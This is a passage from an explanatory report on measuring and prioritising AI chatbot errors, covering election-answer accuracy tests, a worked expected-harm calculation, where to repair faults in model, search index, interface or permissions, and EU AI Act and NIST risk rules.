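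Tests that use deliberately false stories come closer to measuring misconception echoing. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), the rating company NewsGuard found that leading chatbots made false claims in response to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. A year later, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. The two tests used different prompts, so they can't show whether chatbots improved.

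Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several groups tested answers about voting, and their results varied widely:

- In May, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.
- In September, Nix (2026), in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*, reported that nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated.
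- In October, Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. They judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

The October test is the most useful for ranking because it separates errors that could make someone lose their vote from harmless ones. It covered seven chatbots and AI search products, and its questions came from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

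The type of failure varied by language. The products gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A ranking based only on false statements in English would leave this problem out.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed the result. As NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026), the company said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies use to build products on the model. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web version.

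If Anthropic is right, the test partly measured a different deployment from the one most voters use. The error rate would still matter to companies that build on the developer interface, because their users would get the model without those safeguards. The testers could settle the question by giving both versions the same prompts on the same day and publishing both error rates.

Elections also show how traffic weighting works with real proportions. In Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting. Suppose voting questions make up the same share of the imaginary chatbot's traffic, and 5.9% of its answers to them are misleading. Suppose also that one in five of the misleading answers goes uncaught and costs someone a vote, which the company counts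 as 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm per 10,000 voting answers is then

590 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 118,000

This is 18 times the chatbot's figure for fabrication. But averaged over all the chatbot's answers, it is about 600 units per 10,000, less than the harm from recall errors. Voting questions would rank last on the chatbot's list, even in the week before an election, unless the company updated the traffic share.

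The severity floor would catch the problem if the company treated voting questions as a separate deployment. The chatbot would let through 118 severe errors per 10,000 voting answers, and the floor allows only one.

### Where to repair each fault

The best place to repair a fault depends on where it arises and which products share it. A company can change the model, the search index, the interface or an agent's permissions. Many companies rent a model from another developer and can't retrain it themselves, so they fully control only the index, the interface and the permissions.

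The model is the right place to fix faults that appear in every product, such as repeating a common misconception. But retraining changes all the products at once, so the company has to retest each of them. For example, a model retrained to challenge users more often might give better answers in the chatbot but dispute valid refund requests in another product.

If the search step returns an outdated policy or misses a statute, the search index needs repair. To distinguish this fault from a model error, an engineer can give the model the correct document by hand and ask the question again. If the answer is right, the search step was at fault. If it is still wrong, the model misread the document, and a better index won't help.

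Some faults come from the interface. Westlaw's tool for comparing state laws accepted only 300 characters, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the context from their questions. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when they asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%. Kahl and colleagues think one fixed prompt for every department contributed to omissions in the hospital tool's summaries of patients' notes, because emergency doctors and family doctors need different details.

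An interface can also hide an error that the user would otherwise catch. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat claims from overruled cases without citing the cases. They suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case with a warning flag. This left the lawyer with a false claim and no source to check. Showing the case with its warning would be safer.

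Software that checks citations also works outside the model, but it makes its own errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent, found 84.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, was 55%. These figures imply that only about 41% of its alarms were correct, so a lawyer would spend much of the saved time on false alarms.

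Restricting an agent's permissions is the best way to limit the damage it can do. A rule that staff must approve large refunds protects the company from large mistaken refunds whatever error causes them, including errors nobody has listed. It also adds work for staff and delays for customers.

Suppose the company has five possible repairs. Requiring approval would halve all the refund agent's harm, and refreshing its policy index would halve the harm from document retrieval errors. Retraining would remove 30% of the harm from one failure mode in every product.

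| Repair | Place | Harm removed per 10,000 answers, all products | Weeks of work | Harm removed per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of large refunds | Permissions | 930 | 1 | 930 |
| Refresh of refund policies | Search index | 600 | 3 | 200 |
| Retraining against fabrication | Model | 1,464 | 8 | 183 |
| Retraining against misconception echoing | Model | 1,380 | 8 | 173 |
| Citation checker for the legal tool | Interface | 160 | 2 | 80 |

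The two model repairs, both forms of retraining, remove the most harm, but they take so long that two local repairs rank above them. Once staff approve large refunds, the policy refresh would remove only 100 units of harm per week and would rank below both model repairs. The citation checker was the best repair when the company considered the legal tool alone, but it ranks last here because that tool gives only a tenth of the answers. Applying the severity floor moves the checker back to the top.

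The company therefore needs a separate list for each product to find its faults, and a calculation across all products to decide how to divide its engineers' time. That calculation should compare fixes, not failure modes, because "fabrication" may need one fix in the chatbot and another in the legal tool.

### Rules that tie risk to its context

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Providers of high-risk systems must identify the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that a system poses when used as intended. They must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level and keep the assessment up to date.

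Under the EU AI Act, whether most software counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research and interpret the law, but not the same tools when a law firm uses them. It also includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not every chatbot that might tell someone when the polls close. A customer-service agent that issues refunds isn't on the list.

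The Act also generally requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risks that could spread widely through the products built on them. European law therefore requires something like both lists, one for the model and one for each high-risk use, but it doesn't specify which kind of error to fix first.

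The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework likewise treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. It recommends that organisations document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact using evidence such as the expected use, experience in similar contexts and reports of past incidents. It also recommends testing a system in conditions similar to those of its deployment, and setting priorities by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. Considering resources would allow an organisation to rank failures by harm removed per week of work.

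FMEA, unlike either text, makes detection a separate part of risk. But both texts refer to the probability of harm or of a harmful event, not the probability of a wrong answer, so a company estimating that probability can take into account the errors that people catch in time. It can't justify neglecting a product by its small share of traffic. If the imaginary company sold its legal research tool to European courts, it would have to assess the risks of that use even if only one question in a thousand came from judges.
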